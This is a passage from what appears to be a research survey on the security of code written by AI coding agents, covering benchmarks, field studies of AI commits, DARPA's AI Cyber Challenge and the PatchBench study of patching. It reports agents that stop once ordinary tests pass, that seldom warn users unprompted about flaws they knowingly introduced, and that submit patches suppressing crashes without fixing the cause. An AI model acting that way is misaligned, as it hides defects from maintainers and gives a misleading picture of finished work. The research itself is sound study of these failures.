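The agents in Endor Labs' tests had instructions to follow security best practices, so a general reminder doesn't solve the problem. More specific help gives mixed results. One version of BaxBench's prompt names the dangers its tests look for. In the small run above, this raised the number of secure applications from 17 of 26 working ones to 23 of 27. When an agent built the same 28 applications in another framework, Flask, the share of working applications that were secure rose from 75% (18 of 24) to 83% (15 of 18), but the number fell because the agent broke more applications. With so few applications, either change could be partly luck.

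Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off between security and function on real projects. Telling the agent exactly which category of flaw to avoid raised the share of features that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, but lowered the share that worked from 57% to 55.4%. Users could rarely give that hint because they would have to know the flaw in advance, so the researchers also had the agent list the likely dangers itself before writing any code. With this method, 14.5% of features were both working and secure, but the share that worked fell to 50%. There was usually only one correct category per task, and the agent often missed it despite naming about seven.

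Instructions may have limited effect because agents stop too soon. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts from a more secure agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, with those from a less secure one, based on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan for hidden security risks or test for them, and it tended to stop once the ordinary tests passed.

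They then trained the Qwen model on exercises in spotting risks and writing security tests, as well as on examples of secure code. A further round of training gave half credit for code that worked and full credit only if it was also secure. On web applications like those in the training data, the share of results that were both working and secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%. Scores were lower on features in real projects. On one set, the best version went from 13.3% to 15.3%, while training only on examples of secure solutions lowered the score to 9.3%. On SusVibes tasks with kinds of flaw that were absent from the training data, the best version went from 7.7% to 19.2%. The trained models also did slightly better at ordinary programming. Training can apparently make a model's code more secure without making the model worse at programming, though most of the features written for real projects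 were still insecure or broken.

### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

A project's existing code also affects what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents copy flaws from that code, whether they also copy good practice, and how instructions change this. They also asked whether flaws unrelated to the task matter and whether agents recognise the flaws they introduce.

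Their first experiment had 96 tasks, each to build a new web application in a folder that already held up to five others. The new application did not depend on the existing ones. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, then ran the same tasks with the secure versions, the insecure versions or neither in the folder. Agents running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried each task three times.

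The second experiment used 20 places where five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, had once had a memory-safety flaw. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked the agents to write a replacement. In one version of the project, similar code elsewhere contained the safety check that the new code would need, while in the other that check was missing. The experiment tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as well as the first three models, and each agent made five attempts per version. An attempt succeeded if the project built and a proof of concept for the old flaw no longer triggered it.

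All the agents copied from neighbouring code. Compared with having no neighbouring code, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of web applications that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4. The effect was far larger in the C and C++ projects, where the success rate was 35.4 points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was probably larger in these projects because an agent filling a gap in a real project has to read the surrounding code.

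Instructions changed how much the agents copied, but did not stop them. Telling them to follow the existing style, a common request in real projects, widened the gap in C and C++ to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder about security each narrowed the gap, but 11 to 32 points remained. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time next to secure code and 68% of the time next to insecure code. In the web tasks, agents given the warning were also less likely to copy good practice than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seemed to make them rely less on the surrounding code as a whole, rather than avoid only the bad parts.

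Neighbouring code with flaws that could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. Agents apparently copy particular patterns from bad code around them rather than becoming careless in general.

To test whether the agents knew their code was flawed, the researchers took flawed C and C++ code written by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agent identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In separate copies of the same conversations, the researchers asked why it had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it pointed to similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project. But agents rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three never did.

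Having an agent check finished code is therefore a promising safeguard that takes little effort. But the 69.9% figure does not fully measure how well it would work, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed. An agent that also reports many bugs in sound code would waste reviewers' time.

The 35-point gap also may not apply to every coding task. The researchers chose places where a flaw was known to be possible and where similar code existed to copy from. That situation isn't rare, since 253 of the 804 past flaws they screened had similar code elsewhere in the project. They also compared surrounding code that was all good with surrounding code that was all bad, while most real projects have a mix.

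Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next, so that projects steadily get worse. The study covers a single step, but its figures allow a rough estimate of where such a cycle might lead. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time when the surrounding code was secure and 58% when it was insecure. Suppose every failure leaves a flaw, and each new piece of code becomes the surroundings for the next. A project that starts out fully secure would then drift towards a state in which about 18% of these pieces are flawed, and one that starts out entirely flawed would improve towards the same level. On these numbers, copying roughly doubles the long-run rate of flaws, from 9% to 18%, but doesn't make it rise indefinitely.

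This copying also raises the value of hardening, because removing an old flaw that agents would have copied prevents later ones as well. The benefit depends on fixing all the places with similar flaws, since an agent can copy from any that remain.

### From failures per task to flaws per line

None of these percentages can go straight into the accounting as "flaws per line". A task enters a benchmark because it offers a chance to make a security mistake, and most lines of code offer none. A rough conversion would be:

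flaws per million lines = risky choices per million lines × failure rate × share that survive checking

Suppose an agent writes a million lines of code containing 1,000 risky choices, gets half of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes. The finished code has 200 flaws. If it contained 100 risky choices instead, it would have 20 flaws, even though the agent's benchmark score would be the same. The experiments measure the failure rate fairly well for particular kinds of choice, but they don't measure how often such choices come up in everyday work or how many mistakes get past review. This calculation also leaves out flaws that the tests don't cover. SusVibes checks each feature mainly for one historical flaw, and the agent may have introduced a different one.

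An agent's failure rate also has to be compared with the human rate, because when AI writes code that people would otherwise have written, only the difference between the two rates changes the number of flaws. Suppose an agent gets 40% of risky choices wrong and people get 50% wrong. Handing 100 of those choices to the agent results in ten fewer flaws. But if the agent makes 100 risky choices in software that nobody would otherwise have written, it adds 40 flaws, even though it makes fewer mistakes than people would.

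SusVibes doesn't provide a fair comparison between AI and human programmers. People once wrote every feature in it, but the benchmark includes only features whose first human version was insecure, so the original programmers automatically score zero. Fable 5.1's score of 37.4% therefore doesn't show that it is better than people. A benchmark built from agents' past mistakes would favor people in the same way.

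A fair test would give programmers and agents the same new tasks and instructions, then run the same hidden security tests on their code. Perry and Sandoval came closest, but they compared people with and without a 2022 AI assistant. Studies of real projects can compare AI-written and human-written code on a larger scale, but the two kinds of code were often written for different tasks.

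## AI-written code observed in real projects

Unlike benchmarks, studies of real projects examine whatever code people and agents wrote and measure how often scanners flag it and how often someone later fixes or undoes it. Researchers must first work out which code AI wrote, and this is hard.

### How much code AI writes

The companies that build AI models have the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Individual engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that AI writes all of their code (Fortune, 2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). TechSpot's *Google says AI now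 generates 75% of its new code* reports a share of at least 65% for Snap and 20% to 30% in some Microsoft projects. The Microsoft figure dates from April 2025 and is probably far too low by now.

These percentages may not measure the same thing, because "AI-generated" could cover both a line that an engineer accepts from autocomplete and a feature that an agent builds overnight.

For everyone else, the best figures come from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code as well as private projects. Programmers there usually propose a change as a pull request, which a project's maintainers can review before merging it. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests in a month, about six times as many as in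 March.

These figures imply that pull requests not started by an agent also grew, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. People may be programming more, but some of the growth probably comes from AI tools that GitHub doesn't recognise as agents.

### How researchers recognise AI code

Most large studies identify AI code by the traces that the tools leave around it, not by its style. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories, which store a project's code and the history of its changes, for four kinds of trace. Some agents save their changes, called commits, under their own account. Others add a signature to the message describing the commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. The tool Aider puts its name in brackets after the developer's. A project may also contain a settings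 file for an agent, which shows that somebody set the agent up but not which code it wrote.

How much AI-written code researchers find depends heavily on which traces they use. In data up to October 2025, Claude Code's own account had made 28,154 commits. Including commits with its signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. GitHub Copilot had settings files in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 data, but left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

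Pull requests and commits also give different rankings of agents. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, has 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code. The census of commits has 843 from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. This is because projects often squash a Codex pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name, while Claude Code usually commits directly. Labels can also disappear from pull requests, as Codex's did in November 2025, according to Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents*, an index of agent activity.

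Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. All the detections based on an agent's own account were correct. Those based on a message signature were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data, and some of the false matches were human programmers named Claude.

Missed AI-written code is a bigger problem for the census than false matches. At its peak between December 2025 and March 2026, the census counted a little over 320,000 AI commits a month, while GitHub's figures imply about 18 million agent-started pull requests in March alone. GitHub's figures may include private projects, which the census can't cover. Even so, the census is better for comparing the AI commits it detects with other commits than for estimating the total number of AI commits.

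Any AI-written code that a study fails to identify is counted as human-written. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, whichever is safer.

### Scanning files that credit an AI tool

The simplest studies scan code labelled as AI-written and report how much of it has a flaw. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined 733 snippets from Copilot and two similar tools, and found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones.

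Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected a larger sample of 7,703 files by searching public GitHub code for phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They dropped 586 files in which the phrase was not in a comment. CodeQL, an automated code scanner, flagged a weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%).

That figure covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript together. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gives it as the figure for Python alone, but the share for ChatGPT's Python files was higher, at 16.2%. The share was 8.7% for ChatGPT's JavaScript files and 2.5% for its TypeScript files.

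The 12.1% figure is weak evidence on whether AI code is safer or riskier than human code, because Schreiber and Tippe did not scan any human files for comparison. They collected the files in February 2024, and more than nine in ten had comments crediting ChatGPT, so the sample is mostly code that people copied from an early chatbot. They also assumed that the AI-written part of a file began at the comment crediting the tool. The first security weakness typically came 43 lines after that comment, so some of the flagged code may be the developer's own. Schreiber and Tippe acknowledge that developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be less experienced than those who don't.

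### What happened to AI commits afterwards

Khosravani and Mockus compared AI commits with human ones using two measures. The first is how often somebody later reverted (undid) a commit. The second is how often an AI commit was the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in that file.

| Agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted | AI commits just before a human bug fix, relative to chance |
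|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Suppose Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits. If authorship had nothing to do with bugs, Claude Code would also have made about 30% of the commits that came just before a bug fix. A ratio of 0.33 in the last column means it made only about 10% of them.

The ratio was well below 1 for all three agents, meaning that people had to fix files less often than usual after an agent had changed them. If AI commits caused more bugs than human ones, the ratio should be above 1. Khosravani and Mockus therefore read the result as evidence against the idea that AI commits are systematically more defective.

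They also call this timing measure the weakest of their quality evidence. Their data lacked between 15% and 46% of the commits made after the study window, so the commit recorded just before a bug fix was often not the one that actually preceded it. Even in complete data, the last change to a file need not have caused the bug. As a check, they traced 357 bug fixes back to the exact lines involved, and the two methods agreed on whether AI or a person was responsible in 99% of cases. But the line-by-line method attributed only 1.1% of the bugs, or about four, to AI, so a method that always attributed bugs to a person would also have agreed with it about 99% of the time.

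The measure also counts only bug fixes made by people, so it leaves out bugs that agents both introduce and fix. This could matter a lot, because *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written code.

The revert rates don't depend on the order of commits, so they are more reliable evidence that Claude Code's and Aider's changes tended to last. But maintainers usually revert a change because something has visibly broken, and a security flaw can go unnoticed in working code for years, as many did in OpenBSD. Claude Code has existed only since February 2025, so flaws of this kind in its changes may not have been found yet.

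### Five agents and their human colleagues

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor, and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The human pull requests come from 810 projects in which agents were also active. Kraishan looked for security weaknesses directly by searching the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns typical of eight classes.

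| Weakness | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight classes | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85) |
| Password or key written into the code | 0.9% | 2.2% | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.62) |
| Code that runs text as a program | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the weakness was less common in agents' pull requests. Kraishan found no statistically significant difference for the other six classes: SQL injection, shell command injection, unsafe loading of stored data, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and unsafe file paths. Weak cryptography and cross-site scripting were somewhat more common in agents' code, but the numbers were small.

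The agents differed widely. At least one of the weaknesses appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of Codex's and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Passwords or keys appeared in 0.5% of Codex's and Cursor's pull requests and 3.3% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's figures are based on only 241 pull requests, and its typical pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for a person, which leaves more room for mistakes. Per line, all five agents were close to the human level, though Claude Code was slightly above it. The agents' overall advantage over people came from the largest pull requests, and the study found no difference between the two groups in smaller ones.

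Results after merging were also mixed. Kraishan found reverts within 90 days for 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. These rates are far higher than those in the census, probably because Kraishan counted any revert-style commit to the file that a pull request had changed most, which may have included reverts of other people's changes to the same file.

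No agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code. The median for Claude Code was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for human code. Much of that gap exists because Claude Code's pull requests were very large, since its raw number of follow-up commits was only slightly below the human level.

Many of the agents' pull requests also came from different projects than the human ones. Only 9,750 came from the 810 projects that supplied the human pull requests, while the revert figures include 17,756 from Codex alone, so Codex's low revert rate may partly reflect the projects that use it. A search for text patterns can find a password in the code, but not a subtle mistake like the timing leak that an agent wrote into Django's password check in the SusVibes tests.

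Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, also found little difference between agents and people. They traced bug fixes in Python projects back to the changes that introduced the bugs, using 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and the same number from people. When they divided each project's period of agent use into four parts, agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often in all four, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, where it was still very small. This support for Kraishan is not fully independent, because both studies started from AIDev and kept only projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

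### Newer data that favour human code

Xia and Miller followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and got less favourable results for agents. Semgrep, another code scanner, flagged 1.14 times as many security problems per line in agents' commits as in human ones, and 1.51 times as many severe problems. When agents changed a project's list of outside libraries, they also introduced known vulnerabilities at 1.10 times the human rate.

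Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines agents wrote and 2.7% of the lines humans wrote. Security fixes were also about 20% more frequent in agents' code, but that difference could be due to chance. When the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem, because they probably describe different agents. Codex wrote about 65% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's sample. Xia and Miller identified agents by names and signatures in commits, a method that detects plenty of Claude Code's work but almost none of Codex's. Claude Code was the only agent in Kraishan's study whose code had more weaknesses per line than code written by people.

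Xia and Miller's method also has advantages, because they compared agents with people while allowing for differences between projects and file types, and they used more recent data. But a scanner's warnings are not confirmed flaws, and agents may write code in a style that triggers more false alarms. The programming language may also matter. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares likely AI code with similar human code and reports security differences that depend on the language.

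The studies disagree about whether AI-written or human-written code is safer, but none of the pooled differences is very large. They range from about a third fewer weaknesses in agents' pull requests to 50% more severe warnings per line in AI-written code.

### Fewer flaws per line, more flaws in total

The amount of code is changing much faster than this. Suppose people add one million lines of code a year, containing 50 flaws. With AI, they add three million lines a year, with 30 flaws per million. Each line is 40% less likely to contain a flaw, but the number of new flaws rises from 50 to 90.

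The total number of flaws falls only if the flaw rate drops by a larger factor than the volume of code grows. If agents' help led to about 1.6 times as many pull requests, the increase would cancel out the reduction implied by Kraishan's odds ratio of 0.63. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For each engineer to add no more flaws than before, the rate per line would have to fall by 87.5%, and no field study has found a drop close to that. GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

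These multiples exaggerate the growth of code that attackers can reach. Agents may save their work in smaller steps than people do, which raises the number of commits but not the amount of code. Much new code is for experiments or internal tools, and some replaces old code that also had flaws or fixes a known vulnerability. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate its productivity gain. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much faster the world's running code is growing because of AI, but a modest increase would be enough to outweigh even the most favourable of the pooled results above.

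### Code that nobody reviews

All these studies used public code, and most used projects with active maintainers, who decide what gets merged. In Kraishan's sample, maintainers had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's, so the revert rates cover only the code they accepted.

No one reviews the code when a shop owner generates an application with AI and puts it straight online. If reviewers catch 60% of an agent's security mistakes, as in the previous section's example, the same agent leaves two and a half times as many flaws per line in the shop owner's application as in a well-run open-source project.

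Xia and Miller come closest to measuring the effect of review in real projects. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, later commits changed or removed agents' lines more quickly, relative to human lines. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. This is weak evidence about security, because the measure includes every later change, even improvements, and the result was barely statistically significant. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, and all the projects in the study were public and active.

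Some private code is checked at least as carefully as open-source code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code there, though they are judging their own company's product. Code at a large company with checks like these could well be safer than code in the average open-source project.

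At the other extreme, some applications are made by people who can't read the code and don't ask anyone else to. Many of these applications wouldn't exist without AI, so their flaws add to the world's total. The field studies described here don't cover them. To study them, researchers would probably have to start from applications already running on the internet, since many owners never publish their code.

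## Competitions and laboratory tests of AI finding and patching flaws

AI systems also remove flaws, and laboratory tests can measure how well. Researchers can plant a known number of flaws in a program, count how many a system finds, and check whether each repair works. According to Meta (2025), an early Google system repaired 15% of a set of crashes that fuzzers had found. Newer systems do much better, but their scores depend heavily on what the researchers count as a repair.

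### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system had to find and repair flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in detail in *SoK*. Several of them belong to the winning team, though they also had the organisers' records and spoke to all the finalists. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

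The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark and software for handling medical images. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not just recall a published fix. In a third of the 48 challenges, a system received a whole project, as if the maintainers were about to release a new version. In the rest, it received a recent change to the code and had to decide whether the change had introduced a flaw. Eight challenges contained no planted flaws, so systems could find only real ones in them.

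A team earned one or two points for demonstrating a flaw with a proof of concept and three to six, about three times as much, for a patch. It could earn up to one point for judging whether a code scanner's warning was genuine. It could also earn up to seven points for correctly linking its proof, patch and warning for the same flaw, but lost points if it linked the wrong ones. Submissions lost value with time, and the last ones earned half as much as immediate ones. A team that got half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score on that challenge.

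The organisers also tested each patch against every team's proofs of concept. A patch that stopped one crash could therefore fail if another team had triggered the same flaw in a different way.

### Combining fuzzers with language models

All seven systems used fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the challenges, for up to six hours at a time, to see how much fuzzing alone would find. It triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java programs read structured files, such as PDFs and spreadsheets. A fuzzer's random changes seldom produce a valid file, so the program rejects most inputs before it reaches the flawed code.

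A language model can read the code and work out what a valid input looks like. In most of the systems, a model wrote small programs that generated good starting inputs, and the fuzzer then varied these. Five teams also had a model look for suspicious places in the code and try to produce an input that would trigger a flaw there. Its failed attempts were often close enough to be useful starting points for the fuzzer. The fuzzer recorded which parts of the program had run, which helped the model identify the parts it had not yet reached.

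The teams together triggered 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Fifteen were in challenges built around a recent change, which indicated roughly where to look. This is encouraging for checking new code before merging it, because a proposed change narrows the search in the same way.

To fix a flaw, a model looked for the cause of the crash and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, replayed the crash and usually ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the model was given the error message and tried again. Team Atlanta, which won, ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Three teams also asked a language model to judge the patch, and two briefly ran a fuzzer on the patched program.

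### What the final results measure

According to the official results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

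The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. Early reports gave this share as 77% because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, before correcting it to 63. The correction also raised the patched share from 61% to 68%. DARPA describes this 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better models and systems probably explain much of the improvement, but the rules had also become easier. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, and its system had to run in a much more restricted environment.

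DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compares this with bug bounties, where companies pay outsiders hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws. But a "task" can't mean a repaired flaw. Team Atlanta alone spent about $103,000, which was 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its budget for language models. Dividing that one team's spending by all the flaws, planted or real, that the seven teams patched gives about $1,900 per flaw. The $152 figure therefore should not be used to calculate the price of a fix. The $1,900 figure is also a poor guide to what a careful user would pay, because a team trying to win had no reason to save money.

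The totals combine the results of seven systems, and no single system matched them. But many of the failures had little to do with AI. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final. A bug in one team's software kept it from submitting most of its patches, and Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The results therefore probably understate what the AI models of 2025 could do, but they give a fair idea of how hard it was to run them unattended for six days.

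Some individual results are more informative than the totals. One project had the same mistake in five places in a long function, and three teams repaired copies they had not found, because their systems recognised the pattern. Such thorough repair matters if coding agents copy flaws from neighbouring code. In another project, several teams found flaws that none of them managed to patch. Every patching system that Zhang and colleagues examined failed on the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, which leave little trace of where the program went wrong.

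After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes to teams that brought their systems into software used in critical infrastructure. By March 2026, follow-up work had found 83 real flaws in more than 30 projects. Nobody knows how many flaws those projects contained, so the share found can't be calculated.

### Patches that passed every automatic check and were wrong

During the final, software decided whether a patch counted. To measure how often such checks accept a bad patch, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler patching agents. Each agent received the input that caused the crash, so it did not have to find the flaw. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's eight patching agents. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

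Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the flaws, meaning that the program built, the crash was gone and the project's tests succeeded. Two people then reviewed the patches independently and accepted only 33, so 38% of these patches were wrong. MultiRetrieval's patches passed the same checks for 57 flaws, but only 31 were correct, an error rate of 46%.

The mistakes varied. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the agents often limited the number of repetitions instead of correcting the loop. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another removed a step that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it.

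The better finalists made fewer mistakes of this kind. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were 79% of those from Trail of Bits, the security company that finished second. Two other teams got only 32% and 23% right, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Every patch from the team Shellphish was correct. Its system filtered patches strictly and ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes, though Zhang and colleagues suspect it also happened to patch easier flaws.

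The experiment also showed that the main cost of AI patching was checking the agents' work, which took two person-weeks. The two agents used about $340 worth of language model time.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with newer models. The team ran ten combinations of agents and models on the same 63 flaws, gave each up to three attempts per flaw, and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws (71%) and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. The organisers had not yet fully published the planted flaws, so the improvement is unlikely to come from models remembering them from training.

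Even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, and for the weakest, about 40% were. The team sorted all 145 of these wrong patches by type of mistake. The most common mistake was fixing the flaw but changing how the program behaved, for instance by adding a sensible check that also made the program skip later steps. The second most common was hiding the crash without fixing its cause, and the third was adding a check that was too weak.

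Team Atlanta also found a partial remedy, which was to have several agents patch the same flaw and then have a model choose among the patches that passed. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. The model wasn't told which patches were correct, but the team believes a clean repair is easy to recognize next to one that only suppresses the crash.

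### Remembered fixes

Writing flaws by hand, as DARPA did, is expensive, so most tests use real past flaws. As with the SusVibes tests, a model may reproduce the published fixes from its training data.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 C and C++ flaws. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. That score alone would suggest that patching is nearly a solved problem, but on average, 25% of patches from three leading agents were nearly the same as the developers' original ones. The similarity score used for this comparison ignores comments, wording and other details that do not affect how the code works.

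Similarity isn't proof of memory, because a flaw often has one natural repair, and a competent programmer who had never seen the original would write much the same lines. When the researchers gave the models only the flawed piece of code, the share of near-copies fell to 11%. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole project helps a model recall the fix, but it would also help a model work the fix out. The 25% is better read as the share of results that memory could explain, whether or not it did.

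Scores on published flaws are weak evidence of how agents will perform on new ones. PatchBench, the researchers' own test set, is designed to guard against remembered fixes. The researchers moved each old flaw into the newest version of the project that could still contain it, then altered the code around it by renaming variables, reordering blocks and restructuring functions. An agent that remembered the original fix could no longer paste it in. The agents also had no web access. Near-copies of the original patches almost disappeared.

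### Repairing the symptom

PatchBench also tests for the kind of mistake that Team Atlanta's reviewers had to find by hand. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with a 2022 flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the programmer's code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. When the code hands 15 or more values to a function, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. One of its conditions contained a wrong number, so in one situation it left 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine then treated the first value as a list and read memory it should not have touched.

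The crash report covered only the virtual machine, because the program had stopped there. mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to make sure the value was a list. This stopped the crash, so the patch would pass a test that only replays it.

But the compiler still made the same mistake. Other parts of the virtual machine lacked the new check, so similar code could still make them read the wrong memory. And if the first value happened to be a list, the check passed and the program silently continued with the wrong data.

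A patch like this may do harm by making the underlying flaw harder for defenders to notice. Maintainers will probably close the report, and a fuzzer that would once have hit the crash no longer does, although the flaw remains in the stock of flaws.

This happened in other cases too. On the older test set, the original fix for 92 of the flaws lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Of the Codex patches that stopped the crash in these cases, 64% still changed one of the named functions.

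### What PatchBench found

The final set has 213 tasks from 32 projects. The researchers kept only flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions in the crash report, so an agent could not succeed just by looking at those functions. They also examined every original patch by hand and wrote a cleaned-up reference version, since some originals contained unrelated changes.

An agent received the project, the crash report and an input that caused the crash. The researchers then tested its patch in three ways. Fuzzers had produced other inputs that triggered the same flaw, typically a few dozen per task, and the patched program had to run without error on all of them. It also had to run on harmless inputs from the fuzzers without new memory errors and give the same output as the reference version. Finally, it had to pass the project's own tests.

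Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including those that had won the top three places in DARPA's competition. The table shows seven of them.

| Agent and model | Stops the supplied crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
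| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

The top three agents stopped the supplied crash more than 97% of the time but fully repaired just over half of the flaws. Almost a third of the tasks, 67 in all, were not solved by any agent.

The first column also understates how much the models improved at the difficult part of patching, which is repairing the flaw completely. With the same OpenHands software, moving from GPT-5 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of crashes stopped by only two percentage points, from 96% to 98%, but raised the share of complete repairs by 16 points. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or other later models, which may well do better still.

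Most agents had a spending limit of $5 per task. Raising Codex's limit to $25 increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, where it levelled off. The specialised systems from DARPA's competition did worse than general coding agents running the same model. Their designers had built in fixed steps to make up for the weaknesses of older models, and those steps hindered a stronger model. In Team Atlanta's own tests, the choice of model likewise mattered more than the software around it.

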